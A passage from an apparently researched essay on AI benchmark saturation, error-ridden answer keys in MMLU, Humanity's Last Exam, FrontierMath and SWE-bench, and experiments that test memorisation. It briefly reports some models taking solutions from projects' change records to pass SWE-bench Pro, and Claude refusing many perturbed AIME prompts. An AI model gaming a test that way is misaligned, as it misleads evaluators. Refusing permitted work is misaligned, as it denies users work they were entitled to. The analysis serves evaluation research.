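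Majumdar's explanation is that some tasks have a low ceiling. A prompt for a short story leaves open what the reader will like, and an ambiguous question has no single right answer, so no model could get full marks. If he is right, some of these benchmarks are saturated after all. The evidence fits other explanations equally well. Developers may have stopped running their newest models on Natural Questions, the loss of interest that Ott and colleagues describe. The formula's standard error applies to shares of correct answers, so it does not apply to the marks given to stories in the writing benchmarks.

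In slides from June 2026, Akhtar and colleagues cite the first version of ARC-AGI as an example of temporary stagnation. Retiring it during the plateau would have meant losing a useful test. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) proposes separate scores for how well a benchmark separates models and how much headroom it has left, which would distinguish MATH-500 from LiveBench.

### Private test sets and answer formats

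Akhtar and colleagues expected public benchmarks to saturate faster than private ones because of contamination, but they found no significant difference and rejected the hypothesis. The slides list private test sets under the heading "Myth Busting" as something that does not prevent saturation.

The sample is far too small to support that. The paper gives the number of private benchmarks as eight in one passage and four in another. If there were four and secrecy protected them perfectly, none would be saturated. But 29 of the 60 benchmarks are saturated, so a random choice of four would include no saturated ones about 6% of the time, and even perfect protection would have missed the usual 5% threshold for significance. With eight private benchmarks, the difference would have been significant only if at most one of them was saturated. Comparing the index values directly is somewhat more sensitive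 than comparing these counts, but four or eight benchmarks are too few for any method to show much.

Private test sets could also work very well as a safeguard and still show no effect in this study. Hiding the answers makes them harder to recall, but models can still become able to work them out. When several models can, their scores will bunch together on a private test too. A leak, on the other hand, could spread the scores out if only one company's model had trained on the questions.

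The comparison of answer formats has better sample sizes, with 28 closed-ended benchmarks, such as multiple-choice tests, and 31 open-ended ones of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues again found no meaningful difference. With groups of this size, the shares of saturated benchmarks would have to differ by about 25 percentage points to be significantly different, so the result rules out a very large advantage for open-ended answers but not a moderate one. The 14 templated benchmarks did not differ significantly from the other 46 either, but the p-value of 0.10 is weak evidence of a difference and does not show that templates have no effect.

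English-only benchmarks were saturated more often than multilingual ones. Akhtar and colleagues attribute this to age, since the English-only benchmarks were 49 months old on average and the multilingual ones 33. This is plausible, but it assumes that an extra 16 months substantially affects the index.

### Age, size and authorship

Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years. The mean index was 0.51 in the youngest group, 0.52 in the middle group and 0.60 in the oldest. The paper acknowledges that the trend is not statistically significant, but its abstract says without qualification that saturation rates increase with age. If the youngest and oldest groups had about 20 benchmarks each, the standard error of the difference in their saturation rates would be 16 percentage points, which is larger than the 11.6-point difference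 observed.

Age looks more important when the properties are analyzed together. Akhtar and colleagues fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of each property while holding the others constant. It predicts the index from age, number of items, popularity, whether answers are public or private, answer format, templates, languages, authorship and known quality problems. Age and number of items had the most consistent effects. Public or private answers, answer format and templates had no reliable effect.

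The effect of the number of items is partly built into the index. Substituting the first two lines of the formula into R² gives

R² = (s₁ − s₅)² · √n / [ s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅) ]

so for any given pair of scores, more items mean a larger R and a lower S. With scores of 92% and 89%, S is 0.95 for a test of 100 items, 0.85 for 1,000 and 0.59 for 10,000. The classification goes from very high to high to moderate without any change in the models. Longer tests do separate models better, as the formula for the standard error already implies, but the regression adds little independent evidence for it. A study could test the claim by using the raw gap between the top models as the outcome, since n does not enter into that.

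The regression fits the data suspiciously well. Its R² (the usual measure of fit, unrelated to the R above) is 0.884, so it accounts for about 88% of the variation in the index, even though the index depends directly on the top scores and the number of items is the only predictor in its formula. A model with this many predictors, including interactions between them, can fit 60 data points closely even if the relationships don't hold for other benchmarks. The R² measures fit only on the benchmarks used to build the model, and predicting the index for new ones would be a much harder test.

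Akhtar and colleagues attribute the effect of age to exposure. They argue that as developers tune their models against the same benchmark for years, the differences between scores gradually shrink. Their data give little reason to prefer this to a simpler explanation, that models have improved and older tests are now easier for them. If exposure were the cause, heavily used benchmarks should be more saturated than neglected ones of the same age. After controlling for age, however, neither the number of citations (p = 0.12) nor the number of developer reports that include the benchmark (p = 0.73) was significantly associated with the index. The researchers acknowledge that they do not identify the mechanism.

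Benchmarks written by experts had lower saturation than benchmarks of comparable age written by crowdworkers. The p-value reported with this comparison (0.0017) is for the difference in age between the groups, not the difference in saturation. Expert authorship may extend a benchmark's life only by making it harder, since experts tend to write harder questions, and leading models often still have mid-range scores on hard tests, where scores are further apart. The team recorded the best score at each benchmark's release, which gives some idea of its initial difficulty, but they do not list it among the regression's predictors.

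### Missing scores and mastered tasks

Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark may have several leaderboards with different settings, and that many leaderboards lack recent models. Recent models are probably missing most often from benchmarks that developers consider finished. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), neither GPT-5.6 nor Claude Opus 5 has a reported score on MMLU or MATH-500. Once the newest models stop appearing on a leaderboard, the top five stay the same and the index stops changing. Developers may also skip a test because it is expensive or because the result would look bad, so a missing score does not prove saturation.

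The paper lists further limitations. The sample favours widely used benchmarks, and some of these have changed since their release, which a single set of annotations cannot capture. The standard error formula suits accuracy scores but not ratings from head-to-head comparisons, grades from a judge or success rates over several attempts. This affects the study's results because the sample includes translation benchmarks such as WMT and Flores-101, whose scores are not shares of correct answers.

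Akhtar and colleagues also argue that saturation is not bad in itself. If a test is sound and measures a clearly defined skill, top models that score close together near the ceiling may have mastered that skill. Saturation is a problem when the test is too short or too narrow to reveal differences that still exist. The distinction is sensible, but the index cannot separate the two cases, because that takes evidence about the questions themselves. On MATH-500, for example, five models score 98% or above, which suggests mastery, but the team's own annotations record contamination, so the models may have memorized some of the answers.

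The study's advice to benchmark makers includes longer tests, published confidence intervals, regular replacement of questions and a preset rule for when to revise or retire the test. Replacing questions has less support in the study's results than the other recommendations. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench both had a high saturation index even though they receive new questions over time. New questions make memorisation harder, but if they are no more difficult than the old ones, strong models will still get similar scores. The slides also include a warning for regulators, who often cannot update a fixed list of benchmarks as quickly as the benchmarks become outdated.

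## Audits of questions, answer keys and graders

When a model scores high on a benchmark, the questions it still misses may be very hard, or they may be marked wrong because the question is flawed, the answer key is incorrect or the grader rejects correct answers. To find out how many items have these faults, someone has to check them again, ideally more carefully than the people who first approved them.

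In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) labelled the errors in a sample of MMLU questions by hand, checking a question's original source where they could find it. They estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error. If so, a model that answered everything correctly would score between 93% and 94%, and the 92% that o1 reached in September 2024 was already close to the ceiling. The researchers also tried to repair the questions automatically, which proved difficult even when they supplied the type of error.

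### Humanity's Last Exam

The selection process for Humanity's Last Exam favoured faulty questions. The organisers, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), logged over 70,000 attempts to submit a question that leading models could not answer. About 13,000 questions passed this filter and went to expert reviewers. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

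A question with a wrong key passes such a filter almost automatically, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 submissions had a wrong key, nearly all of these 3,500 would have passed and made up 27% of the questions that reached the reviewers. The reviewers could still have caught them, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. Until March 2025, Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the exam, also paid outsiders to report errors.

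Many errors remained in Humanity's Last Exam. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published a check of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used one of its own agents alongside independent specialists, so the audit also advertised its product. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. A contradicted answer may still be right, since papers contain mistakes too. The exam's makers later checked a health-focused part of it themselves and found that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, or 25% under rules closer to FutureHouse's.

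Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam for *HLE-Verified*. They work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models are tested on the exam. Specialists judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, and several models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts then made the final decision, accepting 668 questions unchanged and repairing 1,143. They could not settle the remaining 689.

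More than 27% of the exam may have been sound, because the team accepted a question only if it had evidence that the question was correct, and some repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scoring. The models' results can be used to estimate the share of text-only questions with repairs that do affect scoring. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 9.95 points on all text-only questions. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions must make up 9.95/38.0, or 26%, of text-only questions. The same calculation gives 26% for five of the seven models in the results table, including GPT-5.2.

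The ceiling of the original exam would therefore be about 74% if nobody could match the key on any of those questions. It is probably somewhat higher, because the models got between 8% and 20% of them right before the repair. The unsettled questions lower the estimate. Either way, the ceiling is below 100%, so the best score without tools in August 2026, 59%, left less room for improvement than it appears to.

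The repaired questions were relatively easy for GPT-5.2, which answered 52% of them correctly, compared with about 40% of the rest. This fits the idea that wrong answer keys had let ordinary questions pass a filter meant for very hard ones. However, models also suggested some of the repairs, which may have shifted the new key towards answers that models tend to give. The repairs show no sign of favouring Alibaba, whose Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, slightly less than the average.

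Some of the repairs are also debatable. One question concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the second model would accept the draft if both were the same model. The original answer was less than 100%, because graphics chips produce slightly different numbers in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who has run such a system could defend the original answer.

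### FrontierMath

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review of its own benchmark had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that human reviewers would check them. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, so the errors affected 147 of the original 350, or 42%. Errors affected 38% of Tier 4, where 12 of the 50 problems were corrected and seven were removed.

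The count is more credible because an organisation has little to gain from exposing errors in its own product. OpenAI has a different interest, because it paid for the benchmark and can see part of it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems, with solutions. This access did not obviously help, since over two runs OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved three of those 28 problems and five of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back.

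A system that solved every sound Tier 4 problem and no faulty one would have scored 62% on the original set. The leading system scored 48% in May 2026, about three quarters of that. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected problems, which suggests that few fatal errors remain, since a model is unlikely to match many wrong answers by chance. This inference is weaker if the models that helped check the answer key make the same mistakes as GPT-6 Astra.

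### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is an agentic benchmark of 500 programming tasks from public Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix. A grader then runs tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, after three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) presents an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of the code that the description does not specify. In 26, the tests checked for functions that the description does not mention, and the other seven had miscellaneous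 faults. The audit was not independent, because OpenAI assembled the benchmark and competes on it.

The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. A system that solved every sound task and no faulty one would therefore score 83.6%, or about 84%. More generally, let s be a system's score, f the share of faulty tasks in the benchmark and h the share of those that the system passes anyway. The share of sound tasks it solves is

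q = (s − f·h) / (1 − f)

The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. If h is 0, a system with that score has solved 97% of the sound tasks (q) and has about 14 left. But OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. If all 31 were among the 82, h is 0.38 for that model. A system with the same h and a score of 80.9% would have solved 89% of the sound tasks and would have about 44 left.

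Any score above 84% must include passes on some of the faulty tasks. A model can pass these in several ways, including by recalling the original fix from its training data. One task, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called "edit_only", which the description does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that this parameter might have been introduced around version 4.1, and the model then solved the task. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce details of the original fixes.

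A model can also match the tests by luck. In a task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function named "get_annotation". The description never mentions this name, but it is a natural choice, and OpenAI concedes that some models might arrive at it. A model may also pass by doing more than the description requires. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests cover that bug and two related ones.

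Repeated runs would help to distinguish recall from luck, because a model that remembers a fix should pass nearly every time, while one that guesses an arbitrary name should pass only occasionally. OpenAI does not report how consistently GPT-5.2 solved the 31 tasks. It gives strong evidence of recall for the tasks it shows, but does not establish how many of the 31 tasks the model solved from memory.

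### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit. By then the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

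The implied ceiling is above 70%, because some of the broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix can pass, which raises scores. This fault was the engineers' most common choice for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents' review chose it for 4.1%. Leaving those tasks out gives a ceiling of about 75% by the engineers' count and 77% by the agents'.

The best score was still higher than either figure. Unless the reviewers were too severe, the leading model must have passed at least two dozen tasks that it should have failed because of their tests or descriptions. Some models may have copied the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

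OpenAI conducted both reviews itself. The engineers examined only flagged tasks, and they could consult the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion. People who expect faults may find them more readily. Including some unflagged tasks would have shown how often the engineers called those broken too, but OpenAI does not describe such a comparison.

### False plateaus and broken comparisons

OpenAI began its audit of SWE-bench Verified because progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Faulty items can make saturation look like stagnation. Scores can level off below 100% while models keep improving, because most of the remaining failures are on items where even a correct answer is marked wrong.

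If models passed none of the faulty tasks, the share of sound tasks they solved rose from 90% to 97% in those six months, and their failures on sound tasks fell by about two thirds. In the raw scores, failures fell by only a quarter. But the same scores are also consistent with no progress on sound tasks. The rise of six points is 30 tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 that were supposed to be almost impossible. If the earlier leader passed none of the faulty tasks and the later one passed 31, the entire gain came from faulty tasks. Only results for individual tasks would show which account is closer to the truth.

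Correcting faulty items removes a false plateau but makes new scores no longer comparable with older ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4, a month after the leading system scored 48% on the original. If the earlier system's success rate on the repaired problems had matched the highest rate it could have had on the sound ones, it would have scored about 77% on the new set. On that assumption, the correction accounts for 29 points of the 40-point difference.

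Running older models on the new set makes scores comparable again. When Zhai and colleagues tested seven models on both versions of Humanity's Last Exam, each scored roughly 8 to 11 points higher on the new one, and no model overtook another. Epoch AI also found similar rankings on the two versions of FrontierMath. Errors in these benchmarks therefore seem to have affected models' scores more than their rankings.

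Partial corrections can create score differences between models. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch fixed two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. It only had to regrade old answers for the first, but the second required new runs, and Epoch reran only models that had scored above 10%. GPT-5.2 Pro gained credit for both problems, worth about four points, while weaker models could not gain credit for the second.

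### What the error rates apply to

The auditors chose their items in different ways, so the percentages below do not rank the benchmarks by quality.

| Benchmark | Auditor | Items examined | Faults found | Auditor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Gema and colleagues | Hand-labelled sample | About 6.5% of the benchmark (estimate) | None apparent |
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | FutureHouse | 321 text-only questions | About 30% contradicted by papers | Builds the kind of agent it used |
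| Humanity's Last Exam | Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 questions | Wording or answer changed in about 26% of text-only questions (calculated from scores) | Employer's models compete on it |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | All 350 problems | 42% | Runs the benchmark, with OpenAI funding |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently | 59.4% of those examined | Assembled the benchmark and competes on it |
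| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI | 286 tasks flagged by a filter | 27.4% or 34.1% of all 731 | Competes on it |

OpenAI audited tasks in SWE-bench Verified that a strong model kept failing. Such tasks are more often faulty than the rest, so the 59.4% rate is a poor estimate for the full benchmark. The 16.4% figure is probably too low, because it counts the other 362 tasks as sound although the audit did not cover them.

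This gap matters less for the ceiling than for lower scores. Since o3 solved those 362 tasks consistently, their tests must accept at least one solution that a model can produce, unless o3 had memorised the fixes. Any faults in those tests are more likely to let incomplete work pass, which an audit of failed tasks cannot detect. The 84% estimate is therefore reasonable as a ceiling, but scores below it may include some points for incomplete work.

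## Experiments with rewritten and newly written questions

The audit of SWE-bench Verified did not determine how many tasks models had solved from memory. To test for memorization, researchers write new questions that require the same skill as the old ones, or alter the old ones, and compare a model's scores on the two sets. A model that relied on having seen the old questions should score lower on the new or altered ones.

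The term "memorisation" covers three different things. Exact-item recall means the model reproduces an answer it saw in training. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) limits the term to this case, the near-verbatim retrieval of earlier text, which typically fails once the wording changes much. Near-variant recall means the model reuses the solution to a similar problem, whether or not it fits. Format training means the model has become good at one type of problem by training on many examples of it.

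A model cannot answer a new question in the same style by recalling that exact question, and it is less likely to succeed by recalling a similar one. Training on the question format, a particular concern with the ARC-AGI puzzles, helps equally with old and new questions, so comparing scores on the two cannot detect it.

Models do recall exact benchmark items. When OpenAI tested whether models remembered fixes from SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, wrote out details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers.

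Researchers have also deliberately added test questions to training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) did this with small models and the MATH test set. Including a single copy of the test set gave better results than the researchers estimated any amount of training on clean data could. But the gain depended on how randomly the model chose words and on the length of the solution, and it shrank with further training on fresh text.

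*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) describes a way to distinguish the kinds of recall. It leaks 660 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions to a model, once in their original wording and once as paraphrases that keep the numbers and answers, and holds back the other 659 as a comparison group. Outsiders cannot do this with a commercial model because they don't control its training, so they have to compare old questions with new ones.

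### What a five-point drop can mean

Suppose a model scores 95% on an old set of 1,000 questions and 90% on a new set of the same size. The standard error of the difference is 1.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from 2.7 to 7.3 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the new set may be slightly harder.

People who have seen neither set can help measure how much harder the new questions are. Suppose they solve 80% of the old questions and 77% of the new ones. Under the normal-curve formula for exam scores, a shift in difficulty that lowers a score from 80% to 77% lowers a score of 95% only to 93.8%, because a strong solver has few questions near the limit of its ability. Harder questions then account for 1.2 points of the model's 5-point drop, leaving 3.8 unexplained. If the human score fell to 68% instead, harder questions would account for the whole drop, even though the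 model's scores would be the same.

The human scores are uncertain too. With 1,000 answers on each set, the three-point difference has a standard error of 1.8 points. The calculation also assumes that a change in difficulty affects people and models equally, which may be wrong.

Even a drop that comes entirely from recall does not directly measure how much the model has memorised. Let a be the share of questions that the model can solve without recall, and c the share of old questions whose answers it remembers. If these are unrelated and the two sets are equally hard, then

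old score = a + c(1 − a)

drop = c(1 − a)

because remembering an answer adds to the score only where the model would otherwise have been wrong. With a at 90%, a drop of five points means that c is 0.05/0.10, or 50%. The model has memorised half of the old set. A weaker model that remembers just as much but can solve only 50% of the questions would drop by 25 points.

### New problems for GSM8K

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built GSM1k, a set of problems matched to GSM8K. Annotators wrote 2,108 problems without help from language models, using GSM8K problems with the same number of steps as examples. Other annotators solved the problems without seeing the intended answers, and the team discarded any problem where the answers differed. The team then reviewed the problems again and selected 1,205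 whose answers were similar in size to those in GSM8K.

Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.36 on GSM1k and 4.07 on GSM8K, so the new set seems no harder. But with so few people, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about half a problem fewer on GSM1k to one more, and the exercise measured speed more than accuracy. In another check, people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Two language models from before GSM8K's release also had similar scores on both sets, but models that weak solve very few such problems, so their scores are little evidence that the sets are equally hard.

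The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about eight points. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's questions word for word also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that recall contributed to their GSM8K scores.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for why the best models scored about as well on the new questions as on the old ones. These models may be able to solve the problems whether or not they have seen them, or their developers may have removed test questions from the training data more carefully. The researchers lean towards the first explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score did not drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that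 model alone.

The formula for the drop supports this reading. If every model in a family had memorized the answers to 30% of GSM8K's problems, a model that could solve half of the new problems would score 15 points lower on them than on GSM8K, while one that could solve 95% would score only 1.5 points lower. The best models' similar scores on both sets therefore don't rule out substantial contamination.

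For the same reason, GSM1k is of very little use for testing the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. Developers were already reporting GSM8K scores above 95% for top models in mid-2024. A model that solves 98% of the new problems can score at most two points higher on the old ones, even if it has memorised every old answer. The team had also committed to publishing GSM1k by June 2025, after which developers could have trained on it.

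Harder questions leave more room for scores to differ. *From Small to Large* (2026) checked which medical exam questions each of twelve models could reconstruct from memory. The models scored 7.4 points higher on those questions than on the rest, and the gap grew to 14.5 points when they had to answer without multiple-choice options. Part of the gap may arise because questions about common medical facts are easier both to reconstruct and to answer. The study also found that when a large model beat a smaller one from the same company, its advantage came from questions it was less familiar with. Better recall of the test therefore doesn't seem to explain why the larger models did better.

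### Changed names, numbers and conditions

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates in which the names and numbers could change, and filled in each template 50 times. This gave them 50 versions of the same 100-question test, on which they compared 25 models.

21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing only the names, which had a fairly small effect. Adding a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer lowered scores by up to 65%. The researchers suggested that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot perform genuine logical reasoning.

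Some of this evidence is weaker than it appears. Mirzadeh and colleagues stress how much scores vary between versions, with the best and worst about 15 points apart for the small model Phi-3.5-mini. But if a model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of four points, and the best and worst of 50 such tests would typically be about 18 points apart. The variation shows that the model makes mistakes, but not why.

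The count of 21 out of 25 looks more convincing. If each model were equally likely to score higher on the originals or on the new versions, 21 or more would score higher on the originals about once in 2,000 cases. However, all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those had slightly easier numbers than the new versions, nearly all the models would score lower on the new versions.

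Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the numbers in GSM-Symbolic are larger than those in GSM8K, although GSM-Symbolic's makers had meant to keep the ranges close. The share of numbers below a given size differs between the two sets by up to 12 percentage points. The makers had reported that models' arithmetic stays accurate over the wider range, but Długosz and colleagues list limited arithmetic among the weaknesses of the models whose scores changed.

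They also tested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using a method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only eight models' scores changed significantly. The other twelve models' scores may also have dropped, because a test with 100 templates can easily miss a drop of two or three points.

Phi-2, a small model, solved more than half of the new problems in GSM1k despite a six-point drop in its score. A model that could only recite would fail nearly all of them, so such results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models cannot reason at all. It is more useful to ask how much of a score depends on familiarity with the problems.

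*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) adds red herrings to graduate economics problems without changing the correct answer, to test whether a model gets distracted. Comparing the same task with and without a red herring rules out the possibility that performance dropped because the set of questions was harder. However, a drop would not show that the model had seen the original problem before, since it could also occur on a new one.

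*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tests more directly whether models recall answers to similar problems, by subtly changing a condition in classic problems. The performance of leading models of the time fell by more than 50%, and neither extra instructions nor worked examples fixed the problem. Some models may have treated the change as a misprint and answered the classic version instead. The paper acknowledges this difficulty and calls for a remedy that does not make models too strict about typos.

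Newer leading models cope better with changes to the text alone. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) makes 13 mechanical changes to the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Of the eight models tested, the leading ones largely kept their scores, except for Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight models lost up to 54% on average. These results are weak evidence of whether models remember the problems, because a model that can decipher the altered text may still remember the original, and one that fails may be unable to read it.

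*MemoReason* (2026) gets closer to separating recall from sensitivity to wording. It replaces the real entities in a document with fictitious ones, then asks questions that require reasoning about the document. All nine models did significantly worse than on the original document when the replacement changed the correct answer, but only three did when the answer stayed the same. In the latter case, the changes in score ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5. Unfamiliar names should make both kinds of question harder, so remembered facts about the real entities probably explain much of the difference.

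### Questions newer than the model

A date split compares a model's scores on questions from before and after the end of its training data. LiveCodeBench allows this comparison because it records when its programming problems were released, and LiveBench regularly adds new questions. If the developer reports the training cutoff correctly and the new questions are not copies of old ones, the model cannot answer them by recalling the exact questions from training. But nobody has matched the two groups for difficulty.

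In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on SWE-bench Verified and on 110 tasks created after the model's release, taken from SWE-rebench, a regularly updated benchmark of the same kind. The model solved 46.8% of the older tasks and 17.3% of the newer ones. The gap could come from the model recalling the older tasks, from the newer tasks being harder, or from both.

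Newer questions also tend to be about subjects that people have written less about. On *AssayBench* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the results of biological screening experiments, Gemini 3 Pro did worse on the latest experiments. In a regression, the number of citations explained most of the apparent effect of date. This is consistent with recall, because a model is more likely to have read about a well-known experiment. Widely cited experiments may also have clearer results that are easier to predict.

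### Naming the file to fix

Before a programmer can fix a fault, they have to find the file that contains it. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models only a project's name and the text of a problem report, and asked them to name that file. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It scored 69% on other tasks from the original SWE-bench, 59% on more recent reports from the same projects and 55% on reports from other popular projects. (These are the values in the paper's chart, and the text differs by several points for the last two groups.)

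Without the reports that mention the file outright, o3 still scored higher on SWE-bench Verified (70%) than on the more recent reports (50%).

Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorised specific tasks in SWE-bench Verified. However, engineers selected those tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which may make the file easier to guess. Comparing the other SWE-bench tasks with the recent reports avoids this problem. All ten models did worse on the recent reports, by 9 to 19 points. On average, they scored only 3.5 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than on the other SWE-bench tasks. The models seem to have learned the older state of these projects well, but there is little sign in this test that they had special exposure to the Verified set.

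Another of their tests measures exact-item recall. Given the code just before a passage that the original fix had changed, Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one such passage word for word in 31.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Some passages may be short enough to guess. The researchers ran this test only on that benchmark, so there is no result on unseen tasks for comparison.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, repeated the file-naming test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also counted how often a model found every file that the fix had changed, and in some runs they gave the models a list of the project's files. Each cell in the table below lists the two models' results in that order. BeetleBox is another collection of problem reports from public projects.

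| Source of reports | All files, report only | At least one file, report only | At least one file, with file list |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% / 63% | 73% / 71% | 84% / 82% |
| BeetleBox | 12% / 12% | 43% / 45% | 69% / 60% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17% / 19% | 35% / 39% | 87% / 82% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% / 8% | 34% / 30% | 74% / 70% |

The first column of results exaggerates the models' advantage on SWE-bench Verified. When Claude 3.5 named at least one correct file in BeetleBox, it missed another in more than 70% of cases, so most of those fixes involved several files. On SWE-bench Verified, it missed another in only 11% of cases. It is fairer to count how often the model named at least one correct file, which was 73% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 43% on BeetleBox.

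With the file list, both models did about as well on the January 2025 reports as on SWE-bench Verified. They could usually pick out a relevant file by its name, but without the list they didn't know which files existed. Much of their advantage on SWE-bench Verified may therefore come from knowing how its 12 well-known projects are laid out. Prathifkumar and colleagues attribute the advantage to recall of the benchmark's tasks, but their data do not distinguish this from knowledge of the projects.

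### Disguising a familiar project

Chen and colleagues changed how the code looked but kept each task the same. They reworded the problem description, reordered the code within files, rewrote the passages near the fault, and renamed the project's files and functions. For example, Django's class QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. They used the original tests to confirm that the reordered and rewritten code still worked and still contained the fault.

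With all four changes, the share of tasks solved fell from 46.8% to 35.6% for GPT-5.4-mini, from 44.6% to 36.2% for GPT-5.1 and from 72.8% to 66.8% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's score fell by 14.4 points, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Rewording the description alone made no difference to the two GPT models' scores and lowered DeepSeek-v4-Flash's by two points. Renaming had the largest effect of any single change, at six to seven points.

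To check whether the disguise simply makes tasks harder, the researchers applied it to the 110 newer tasks. GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.3% of them both with and without it. However, chance could have hidden a drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified, which would have been only four or five tasks. The number of actions the model took is more informative. It rose by 76% on SWE-bench Verified and by 8% on the newer tasks, so the disguise removed something that had helped mainly with the older ones.

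The disguised names probably kept the model from using some legitimate knowledge. In one Django task, the model took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the disguised ones, mostly because it had to search for the relevant code, and it submitted the same fix both times. An engineer who knew Django well would also be slower if someone renamed everything in it. A company whose code is private and unfamiliar to the model should expect results closer to those with the disguised names, while one that works on Django would benefit from the model's familiarity with it.

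## How people were tested on puzzles built to resist memorisation

A model that knows Django well has an advantage on tasks from Django, even if it doesn't remember the particular fix. The ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to prevent models from relying on either remembered solutions or specialised knowledge, so each task has its own rule and should take no expertise to solve. The designers also claim that ordinary people can solve every task, and they and others have tested this on more than 2,600 people.

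### From grids to games

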